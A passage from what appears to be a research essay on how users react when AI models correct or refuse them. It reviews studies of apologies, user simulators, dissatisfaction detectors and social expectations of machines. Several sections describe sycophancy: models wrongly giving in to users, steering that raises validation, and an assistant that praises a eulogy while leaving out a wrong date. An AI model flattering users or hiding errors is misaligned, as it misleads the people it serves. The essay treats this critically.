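Anthropic could use its own records to study how users respond to fallbacks. The August update stopped many harmless biology questions from triggering a fallback to a weaker model, while questions about virology and toxicology still triggered one. If people who asked the harmless questions began to return more often after the update, and people who asked about virology did not, the earlier fallbacks had probably been driving users away. To study responses to justified restrictions, the company could record whether users explained their purpose, continued with the weaker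 model or left.

### What students did after apologies and stated limits

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* recorded behaviour in ordinary use. Thirty-six undergraduates donated 10,536 messages from their conversations with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Ammari and colleagues sorted the messages and ChatGPT's responses into categories, then tested which categories predicted how much a student used ChatGPT in the following week and how long the student kept using it.

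Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of increased use, ahead of every kind of completed task. The researchers call this "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right. Students who had to keep revising their prompts, asked for clarification or expressed frustration were more likely to stop using ChatGPT.

When ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined before attempting the task, this reduced engagement at least as much as an outright error did. This is the closest evidence from real conversations that a correct reply can drive users away. A model that can't open a link should say so rather than invent a summary. But the category of stated limitations doesn't separate true ones from false ones, and some students may have left because they needed a tool that could do the job.

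The finding about apologies may instead reflect which students object. ChatGPT usually apologises after a user objects, and students who object may already be more committed. An assistant may also apologise wrongly, giving in to a student who has mistakenly challenged a correct answer. If such apologies also bring students back, continued use is no better a guide to correct behaviour than ratings are.

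Ammari and colleagues assign each predictor to one of the four outcomes in Burgoon's theory, such as a positive violation or a negative confirmation. The logs record what students typed and when they returned, but not what they expected before each reply. Calling an apology a positive violation because students came back after it would be circular. The sample is also small, and the conversations date from ChatGPT's first 14 months, when many students were still learning what it could do.

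## How well users' reactions can be predicted

To predict how a user will react to a correct reply, a developer would need to estimate three probabilities: that the reply is unexpected for this user in this context, that it is unwelcome, and that it makes the user less cooperative. These often differ. For example, the student welcomed a correction he had not expected, and people who gave a disapproving AI adviser lower ratings still took its advice.

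Each estimate also needs its own data. To find out whether a reply is unexpected, a researcher has to ask people beforehand what they think the assistant will do. To find out whether it is unwelcome, the researcher can ask them afterwards. To find out whether it weakens cooperation, the researcher has to record what users do next and compare that with what similar users do after a different reply. Suppose 90% of users answer the assistant's next question after a vague reply and 84% answer it after a correction. If users were randomly assigned to the two replies, the correction reduced cooperation by six percentage points. No published study appears to have collected all three kinds of data from the same users.

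### What models assume about a user

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* asked language models to state what they assumed about the person writing to them. In the open-ended version, a model described the three most likely kinds of user and gave each a probability. One user had ignored signs reserving parking spaces for groups such as pregnant women, and asked if this was wrong. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed at the reserved spaces, 30% that they wanted justification and 20% that they resented rules. Across messages about personal dilemmas and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

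In the structured version, the model gave nine scores between 0 and 1. Five covered kinds of support the user might want, such as comfort or information. The other four covered how far the user wanted validation, wanted an objective view, was in the right, and knew more about the situation than the model did.

Three annotators labelled each of 90 messages on the same nine scales. The researchers compared these labels with the models' scores using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a message that people rated high than to one they rated low. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect agreement yields 1. The three strongest models averaged about 0.72, but did much better on some scales than on others.

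| What the model had to judge | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| User wants validation | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| User wants information or guidance | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| User is in the right | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| User wants an objective view | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| User wants practical help | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

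The models were good at recognising a wish for comfort but poor at recognising a wish for objectivity. This is a problem because people who want an objective view are probably the most likely to welcome a correction. The annotators were strangers to the people who wrote the messages, so an AUC of 0.72 shows agreement with outsiders' guesses. It doesn't show that the models could predict what the writers wanted, and even less what they expected to get.

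The researchers then looked for the assumptions in the internal activations of two Llama models. They trained linear probes, each of which predicts one of the stated scores from a weighted sum of those activations. In the larger Llama, the probes distinguished high scores from low ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85. These figures are higher than 0.72 because they measure agreement with a model's stated scores rather than with what people thought.

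A probe's weights also define a direction, v, in the model's activations. To strengthen or weaken an assumption, the researchers added αv to the activations during a reply, with α ranging from −4 to 4. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating and more hedged, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating. Within this range, the score from a reward model fell by about 10% at most, whereas steering on sycophancy itself could cut the score by more than half.

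This is good evidence that something close to the stated assumptions affects the replies, although the researchers acknowledge that the directions may also capture related features of the language. Contrary to their hypothesis, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted an objective view made replies more evasive. Steering did little to make models correct false beliefs about cancer, perhaps because it cannot supply medical knowledge that a model lacks.

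Asking for the assumptions could make the next reply more sycophantic than usual. A developer who has an assistant write down what it predicts the user wants before answering might therefore increase flattery unintentionally.

### The gap between expectations of AI and of people

The same researchers argue that models misjudge users because they learned from conversations between people. They tested this with 48 questions worded to invite reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", and 50 Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong in a dispute. The gap of 94% to 58% in expected emotional support, which here includes validation and encouragement, came from the reassurance questions. The gap was smaller for the Reddit posts, at 68% in the human condition and 54% in the AI condition. When the researchers reworded the reassurance questions as plain requests for information,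 the two groups hardly differed.

However, the two groups answered differently worded questions. Participants in the human condition answered "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?", which did not specify who would reply. Those in the AI condition had to imagine putting the asker's question to an AI themselves and say what support they would "primarily expect". Someone may want comfort from an assistant without expecting to get any, so the change from "seeking" to "expect" could explain part of the gap between the two conditions.

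In another test, with more closely matched wording, annotators judged the intent behind either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They again associated AI with more information and practical help. The significant differences reported for this test do not include emotional support or validation. The evidence that people look to AI for information is therefore stronger than the evidence that they want less comfort from it.

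Averages like these are also only limited help in predicting one person's reaction. An assistant that assumed everyone asking the reassurance questions expected comfort would disagree with 42% of the judgments in the AI condition, and assuming nobody did would raise that to 58%. To do much better, it would need to know something about the individual user.

### Signs of dissatisfaction in conversation logs

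Conversation logs might supply that information. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% immediately followed such a reply. The study tested how well models could identify these messages, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flags that are right as a detector moves from flagging few messages to flagging all of them. Random flagging would score 17.8%.

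| Detector | Sees only the assistant's reply | Sees only the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small model trained on the task | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted without examples | 20.3% | 25.9% |

Only the scores in the middle column are predictions, because the others use the user's next message, which arrives after the reaction. BERT-small did almost as well without that message, which suggests that some unwelcome replies are recognisable in advance. But there were so few conversations that its score varied widely depending on which ones the researchers held back for testing. GPT-5.1 did little better than chance when given only the reply. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) likewise suggests that language models may not estimate satisfaction accurately unless developers adapt them to the task.

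These conversations also mix correct replies with bad ones, and most of the dissatisfaction may have been deserved. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches, got a long one and typed "SHORTER". A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise long-winded replies but still miss correct replies that users dislike.

Logs without users' own labels are even harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find messages in which users gave feedback on the previous reply, either directly or by rephrasing a request. The model found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had identified, and 61% of its flags were correct.

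They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. This doesn't show that refusals are harmless, because users who leave after a refusal write no feedback. A detector trained on complaints would therefore have few refusals to learn from. Praise can mislead a detector too, because users tended to praise models that complied with improper requests.

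Conversation length is easier to measure. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that programmers' satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. The researchers explain that long conversations typically begin with output that misses what the user needs, so length probably reflects earlier failures more than it predicts how the user will react to the next reply.

Another way to test whether a model can predict users' objections is to have it fix a reply without seeing the objection. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases in which real users had objected to a reply, and asked two models to improve it. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the objection and in 89% after seeing it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

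A capable model can therefore anticipate many objections, but this test overstates its ability to do so. Every reply in the set had drawn an objection, and the model was told to improve each one, which suggested that something was wrong. An assistant in ordinary use would first have to work out which replies users would object to. The test also relied on a language model to judge whether each problem had been solved, and on these real cases its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

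Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases in which only the revision informed by the user's objection had fixed the problem. A strong model acting as judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases when the larger model wrote the revisions and 54% when the smaller one did. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Still, a developer who used such a judge to predict which reply users would prefer would often get the wrong answer.

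### Language models in the user's place

Developers can also have a language model play the user and see how it reacts. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is the most relevant test of this method. It uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a claim by the user. Several simulators received the same conversations and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether each message pushed back, by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on the user's position.

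| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna pushed back equally often either way. The larger Claude models did push back more when the assistant disagreed, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so the figures for those models are less certain.

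Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21.1% of the challenges that another model judged correct and 48.8% of those judged incorrect, while real users disputed 19.3% and 23.8%. Its figure for correct challenges was close, but it also disputed 16.2% of correct endorsements, compared with 7.2% for real users. Luna therefore underestimated how much more pushback a correct assistant gets when it disagrees with a user than when it agrees. The difference was 5 percentage points for Luna and 12 for real users.

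The figures for real users are also limited because they leave out people who never replied, and real users left slightly more often after a challenge. Huang also selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50, only 8–10% of users pushed back. Pushback also indicates that a reply was unwelcome more than it indicates a loss of cooperation.

Leaving is a clearer loss, and simulators seem to predict it badly. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. For customers who later paid, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who did not, only 13.5% of the simulated messages resisted the sale, compared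 with 25.1% of the real ones, while 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9%. If simulators also underestimate how often users withdraw from an assistant that works for them, they will understate how much unwelcome replies weaken cooperation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who acted as customers of an airline or a shop. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and simulators were less accusatory than people. GPT-5.1 overestimated how willing people would be to use the service agent again. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

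Prompting has not solved these problems. When Chen's prompt allowed the simulator to be uninterested or impatient, its replies became less eager on average, but it still failed to predict which customers would lose interest. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their findings lowered one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test. Huang gave Luna examples of how real users had reacted to similar replies, which brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

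Simulators also imitate some demographic groups and dialects more faithfully than others, according to a study by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues cited in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of research on simulated environments. A developer who tested refusals on simulated users could therefore miss harm to the groups that the simulator imitates worst.

### Differences between users

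Even a perfect model of the average user would mispredict many individuals' reactions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified only 47.9% that way. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then complained that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications.

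Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, offer a map of where such differences come from. They adapt a theory by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who explained child development through the settings that surround a child. At the centre they place the relationship between a user and a chatbot that has adapted to that user. Around it are five layers:

- the immediate setting, such as whether the user talks or types, and for what purpose
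- links between settings, such as habits carried from work to home
- decisions made elsewhere, including prices, refusal policies and model updates
- the surrounding culture and its stories about AI
- time, including how long and how often the person has used the chatbot

Fabes and colleagues illustrate the framework with two people whose chatbots gently question their plans. Person A is young, uses a paid chatbot for research, likes technology and has had 800 exchanges with it. She takes the challenge as a useful reality check and trusts the chatbot more. Person B is older and lonely, has read alarming stories about AI, and has had 80 exchanges with a free companion bot. He takes the same challenge as a cold rejection and trusts the bot less.

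The example is plausible but hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test the framework. Fabes and colleagues call the framework descriptive and do not estimate how much of the variation each layer explains. The two people in the example differ in every layer, so we can't tell from it which differences matter. Even if each of the six parts had only two states, there would be 64 kinds of user to compare. A researcher could test the framework by predicting reactions from the text of the reply alone, then adding facts about the user and setting. The test would be whether the added facts improved predictions for people whose data wasn't used to build the model.

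There is evidence that some individual differences help predict users' reactions. In the Karlsruhe experiment, a short delay made a chatbot seem more human to newcomers and less human to experienced users. People who generally trusted AI also changed their minds more when an AI argued against their conspiracy theories.

That second result is the closest anyone has come to showing that communicator reward valence improves a prediction of this kind, though it concerns trust in AI in general. The log studies and simulator tests did not measure how rewarding users found the assistant before it replied. Even *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, which applies Burgoon's theory, leaves out how rewarding the students found ChatGPT itself. A researcher could test whether such ratings help by asking users to rate an assistant before it refuses or corrects them, then comparing predictions made with and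 without the ratings.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer builds a detector that flags correct replies likely to make users less cooperative. The numbers here are invented. The assistant makes 10,000 correct corrections, and after 1,000 of them (10%) the user stops answering its questions. The detector flags half of those 1,000 cases and wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,000. These error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.72 if the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

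Of the 2,300 replies that the detector flags, 500 (21.7%) precede a loss of cooperation. This share depends heavily on the base rate of lost cooperation, b. In general, it equals sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), where s is the share of losses that the detector flags and f is the share of other replies that it flags.

| Users who stop cooperating | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags followed by lost cooperation |
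|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 1,960 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 500 | 1,800 | 21.7% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 38.5% |

If 10% of users stopped cooperating, the developer would have to cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 20% to about 5.6% for half of its flags to be correct. The detector would still miss 500 of the 1,000 users who stopped cooperating.

Even 21.7% is too high an estimate of how often a flagged reply causes a user to stop cooperating, because some users would have stopped anyway. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 users who stopped had already got what they needed, and only the other 400 stopped because of the correction. If the detector flags half of each group, only 200 of its 2,300 flags, or 8.7%, mark a reply that caused a user to stop. The developer couldn't learn this from the logs alone, because a satisfied user who closes the window looks the same as an offended one. To estimate how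 many users stopped because of the correction, the developer would have to run an experiment that randomly gave some users a different reply.

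## How far the findings carry over to today's assistants

Much of the evidence so far comes from people talking to each other, chatbots with fixed scripts, or robots that an experimenter secretly controlled. Anyone who uses it to predict how people will react when a current assistant refuses or corrects them relies on up to five premises:

1. People apply social expectations to machines.
2. Those expectations are stable enough for researchers to measure them once.
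3. Communicator reward valence works the same way for a machine as for a person.
4. Ratings are a fair substitute for cooperation.
5. The people in the studies resemble the people who use assistants.

Some findings need fewer premises than others to apply to today's assistants. We need all five premises to conclude from Burgoon's experiments on people that users will forgive an assistant they like. Zheng and colleagues tested refusals by chatbots directly, so their results don't depend on an analogy with people, though they still rely on ratings, a single session and an American sample.

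### Social expectations of machines

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves led a line of research known as "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to social cues from a computer, even when they know it is a machine. If so, these responses should not depend on a person's age, knowledge or experience.

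In an experiment published in 1994, a desktop computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave it 5.6 out of 10 on average and the second gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. With a sample of that size, the result rules out an effect as large as the original, but not one of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Participants may also have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected.

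Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, people may stop treating chatbots as social partners once they get used to them. However, the computer in this experiment had no name or face and never called itself "I", whereas today's assistants give many more social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still gave people a stronger sense of human contact, but the effects were generally smaller. That fits Heyselaar's suggestion, although replications often find smaller effects even when nothing has changed.

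The idea is still influential. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases its discussion of politeness on it. Newer experiments partly support it. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt closer to language models that shared their traits, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. But *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners only when it was labelled as human.

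*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. The table shows some of the differences, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the response to machines was weaker.

| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
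|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Acting morally towards the partner | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Saying that they trusted the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Showing trust in their behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

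People trusted and confided in machines about as much as they did humans, but treated them less generously and less morally. The premise that people respond to machines as they do to humans therefore holds for some social responses but not others. A user might believe an assistant's correction as readily as a person's but still feel less obliged to answer its questions.

None of these comparisons directly tests violated expectations. Researchers could test them by having people say whether they expect to get help, then ask for it in a text chat with either a human or an assistant. Some people in each group would receive the same unexplained refusal. If surprise at the refusal reduced later cooperation about equally with both partners, the premise would hold for refusals, even if people liked the human more.

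### Expectations that change with use

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness, and of how close they felt to it, each rose by about 0.15 points a day. Personalising the chatbot made no measurable difference to these trends.

People's views of how they ought to deal with a chatbot can also change within a week. By the end of the experiment, participants were more willing to agree that people may share intimate information with AI (up 0.74 points), seek friendship from chatbots (0.47) and seek care from them (0.45). However, everyone used a chatbot, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. About 10% of those who started dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

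Older studies found the opposite trend. Heyselaar describes one in which people chatted with a social chatbot over three weeks and rated it less intimate, believable and likeable each time. In research on robot tutors, children at first learned more from the robot than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. Today's chatbots may stay interesting for longer. Or five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off, since *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research that recommends at least four weeks to detect nonlinear changes.

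A single surprise may change people's expectations of an AI faster than their expectations of a person. In six studies described in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), people believed that AI's performance varied less than humans' did, so the same improvement or decline changed their impressions of an AI more. Users may therefore take one refusal by an assistant as a sign of what it will always do, whereas they might put a friend's refusal down to a bad day. A second refusal by the assistant would then surprise them less, so an experiment with a single refusal could exaggerate how often users are surprised in the long run.

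Behaviour seems to change more slowly than opinions. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individual users' messages became only 6–10% more complex. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users. If two surveys a year apart show different expectations, the reason may likewise be that different people are using assistants, rather than that anyone has changed their mind.

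A panel study could tell these explanations apart. Every month, researchers would ask the same users what they predict an assistant will do in a fixed set of situations and what they think it should do. They would also recruit some new users each time. The study would need to span at least one change of model. If answers from the first month predicted reactions in the sixth as well as fresh answers did, measuring expectations once would be enough.

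### Judging the model, the product or the company

In Burgoon's theory, reward valence includes what a person could do for or to someone in future. An assistant can give or withhold information, practical help and comforting words. But it usually has no status to share, can't introduce users to other people and won't tell others if a user is rude to it. If it has no memory of earlier conversations, a user can also end a quarrel by opening a new chat. Its reward valence may therefore depend mostly on its usefulness, in which case refusing a request withholds the main reward it can offer.

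Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account. They conclude that people value capable machines as instruments about as much as they value humans, but value them less for their own sake. People also held machines less responsible for what happened. This difference was large in online studies where people imagined an interaction (−0.63), but smaller and not statistically significant in laboratory studies where they had a real one (−0.19). There were only three laboratory studies, so it is unclear whether users hold an assistant responsible for a refusal they actually receive.

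It is also unclear whom users would blame instead. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in a web browser. When Copilot didn't find what the students wanted, they often blamed their own prompts. A user who blames their prompt for a refusal may keep cooperating by rewording the request, but rewording won't help if a fixed rule caused the refusal.

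Seymour and colleagues point out that companies build the same few models into many products, and users can't easily tell which model they are using. They also cite research in which people saw different AI agents as a single intelligence, despite evidence to the contrary. An annoying refusal from one assistant could therefore damage the reputation of another. Fabes and colleagues note that users may not know their assistant now feels different because of a company's decision.

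Suppose a man asks the assistant in his bank's app whether his home office is tax-deductible. The underlying model could answer, but the bank has told it not to discuss tax, so it declines. The man might think less of the model, the app or the bank, and a researcher who asks only how much he likes "the assistant" won't know which of them he is rating.

An experiment could separate users' judgments of the model, the product and the company by having them rate each one before and after a refusal. Researchers would tell some users that the model had decided to refuse and others that the company's rule required it. Everyone would then choose between the same model in a different app and a different model in the same app. If a good record protected only the product, reward valence would still matter, but a developer could not assume that it belonged to the model.

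### Ratings and what people do

People can like an AI more and still be less influenced by it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer to match. In another, they preferred a humanlike voice but were more likely to take a robotic one's advice on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. These results don't show that robotic agents get better cooperation, because the AI may have been wrong.

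People also rely on machines they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching staff more than AI but used AI heavily, partly because it was available at two in the morning. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (Fink, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study of self-driving vehicles, found that curiosity and immediate circumstances could outweigh the distrust people reported. A user who keeps returning to an assistant after a refusal may have no other help available.

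People don't always choose what they rate highly. Joshua Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between an empathetic reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. According to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, reports the same pattern.

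How researchers ask a question can also create an opinion. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. On a rating scale, 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation.

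In a second experiment with 2,400 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the chatbot more humanlike by giving it emojis, a name, pauses and more warmth. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale of human likeness. People wrote more to it but did not entrust it with more money in a game played for real stakes.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap in information sharing, a kind of cooperation that matters to assistants. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did not report more intimate conversations than those whose chatbot forgot, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster over the five days. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of details (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

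Returning to an assistant isn't a perfect measure either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used relationship-seeking AI. Over four weeks, their enjoyment of this AI and their desire to keep using it began to diverge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also points out that chat logs record what users say next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide.

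A developer could check whether ratings are a usable substitute for measuring cooperation by running, say, 20 randomised experiments, each comparing two correct replies to the same request. Users would rate the replies, and a week later the developer would check whether they had supplied missing information, acted on corrections and come back. Ratings would be a usable substitute if the changes that raised them most also raised cooperation most. Similarly, medical researchers can judge drugs by a blood test, instead of waiting to see who falls ill, only if drugs that improve the test result also improve health. A correlation between individual users' ratings and behaviour would be weaker evidence, because cheerful people may both give high ratings and cooperate.

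### Who took part

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis were 29 years old on average, and none of the included studies took place in Africa or South America. Most of the studies recorded a single interaction, and no study that used generative AI met the inclusion criteria. Age, sex and region did not reliably change the results, but samples this similar were unlikely to reveal such effects. Some of the robot experiments had even narrower samples, made up almost entirely of students or only of young men.

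Nationality seems to affect how people respond to humanlike chatbots. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human likeness at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In the second, humanlike design increased reported trust among Brazilians, but one version of it reduced reported trust among Japanese participants.

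The contrast between Brazil and Japan is tentative. Each country had 400 participants divided among four versions of the chatbot, or about 100 per version. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries' effects only if the difference is at least about 0.56 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, the experiment would need nearly 800 people per version in each country. The researchers also compared many countries and outcomes, so some differences probably arose by chance.

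Culture could especially affect how users react to refusals. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that politeness differs between cultures, while systems trained mainly on English tend to follow the direct norms of English speakers. A refusal that sounds considerate to an American might therefore seem abrupt in Japanese.

The real users in chat logs may not be typical. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot's users with those in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that many researchers use. People in WildChat resembled Copilot's most active users. Looking up simple facts made up 62% of Copilot tasks at the start of the study and 49% at the end, compared with 32% and 17% in WildChat. Experienced users may know better what an assistant will refuse, so a study based on WildChat could underestimate how often refusals surprise people.

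A company could draw a better sample from its assistant's records by inviting light and heavy users in several countries to take part in the same experiment in their own languages. It could give them corrections and refusals that independent experts had judged correct. It would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the assistant, since they may have reacted most negatively.

### Agents that work for hours

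Some assistants now work as agents, carrying out a long task while the user does something else. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) points out that researchers have studied trust in AI advice extensively, but that it is still unclear how people trust and rely on language-model agents. *Having Lunch Now* studied an agent that starts conversations itself, but its participants were graduate students in technical subjects, and the study was too short to show whether they lost interest.

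An unexpected question is more disruptive when nobody is there to answer it. Suppose a woman asks an agent to sort 40,000 family photos overnight because she needs an album for her mother's birthday in the morning. At 11 p.m. the agent finds 300 near-duplicates and isn't sure whether to delete them. If it stops to ask, she won't see the question until she wakes up, and the album won't be ready. In a chat, she could have answered the same question in a few seconds.

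The agent should stop and ask if pL is greater than c, where p is the probability that deleting the photos is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and c is the harm done by waiting for an answer. Suppose p is 5% and she would give 40 hours of work to get the lost photos back. Then pL is two hours. If waiting means a missing album, and that would be as bad for her as losing three hours, stopping isn't worthwhile. If the agent sets the duplicates aside, sorts the rest and asks in the morning, c falls to a few minutes and asking is worthwhile.

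A developer's rules may still require an agent to stop before it deletes anything. Stopping would then be correct by those rules, but the woman's annoyance would reflect a real loss as well as a disappointed hope. A warning would also help more here than in a chat. If the agent tells her at the start that it will ask before deleting photos, she can answer before going to bed, which prevents most of the loss as well as the surprise.

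Users also cooperate with an agent in different ways, such as giving it access to files, reading its questions and leaving its safety checks on. After one disruptive stop, a user might approve every future action in advance. This would look like growing trust in the agent's records, even though the user had removed the checks that make a correct stop possible. An agent with access to someone's files and money can also do more harm than a chatbot, so its reward valence may depend more on what users fear it could do.

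To study this, researchers could give people agents for real tasks that take several hours. Some agents would tell users at the start where they might stop, and others would not. On reaching a doubtful step, some would halt, while others would set it aside and continue with the rest of the task. The researchers would record how long people took to answer the agent's question, how carefully they read it, and which permissions they gave the agent for its next task.

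## Whether alignment targets should include users' expectations

An alignment target is the standard a developer trains an assistant to meet. An expectation model is an estimate of what a particular user expects the assistant to do in a particular context. Even with a fairly good expectation model, the developer would still have to decide how the assistant should use it.

Suppose a man who will speak at his father's funeral tomorrow pastes in his eulogy and asks what the assistant thinks. The eulogy says that his father fought in the Korean War in 1958, but the fighting ended in 1953. The man expects a few kind words. A developer could treat this expectation in four ways.

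| Use of the expectation | Reply to the man |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Lists the wrong date, two clichés and an overlong sentence |
| Use it only to choose wording and timing | Makes the same points, but starts with the best passage and explains gently why the date matters |
| Let it help define what is correct | Mentions the date and leaves the clichés alone, because people don't edit a mourner's style the night before a funeral |
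| Reward the assistant for meeting it | Praises the eulogy and leaves out the date |

Shared expectations can help define correct behaviour if they concern what anyone in the assistant's position ought to do, not just what people predict it will do. If most people predict that a chatbot will flatter them, that doesn't make flattery correct. Correctness also doesn't depend on how a particular user reacts.

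### Why a developer might include expectations

A correct reply that drives the user away may help nobody. Suppose 40% of people in this man's position would fix the date after reading a list of faults, and 70% would after a gentler reply. An assistant that ignored expectations would then leave 30 more speakers in every 100 with the wrong date. This is a good reason to word the correction carefully, but not to omit it, since almost nobody would then fix the date. The argument is weaker for refusals that protect someone else. Refusing to help the woman get into her husband's email account still protects him, even if she leaves in disgust.

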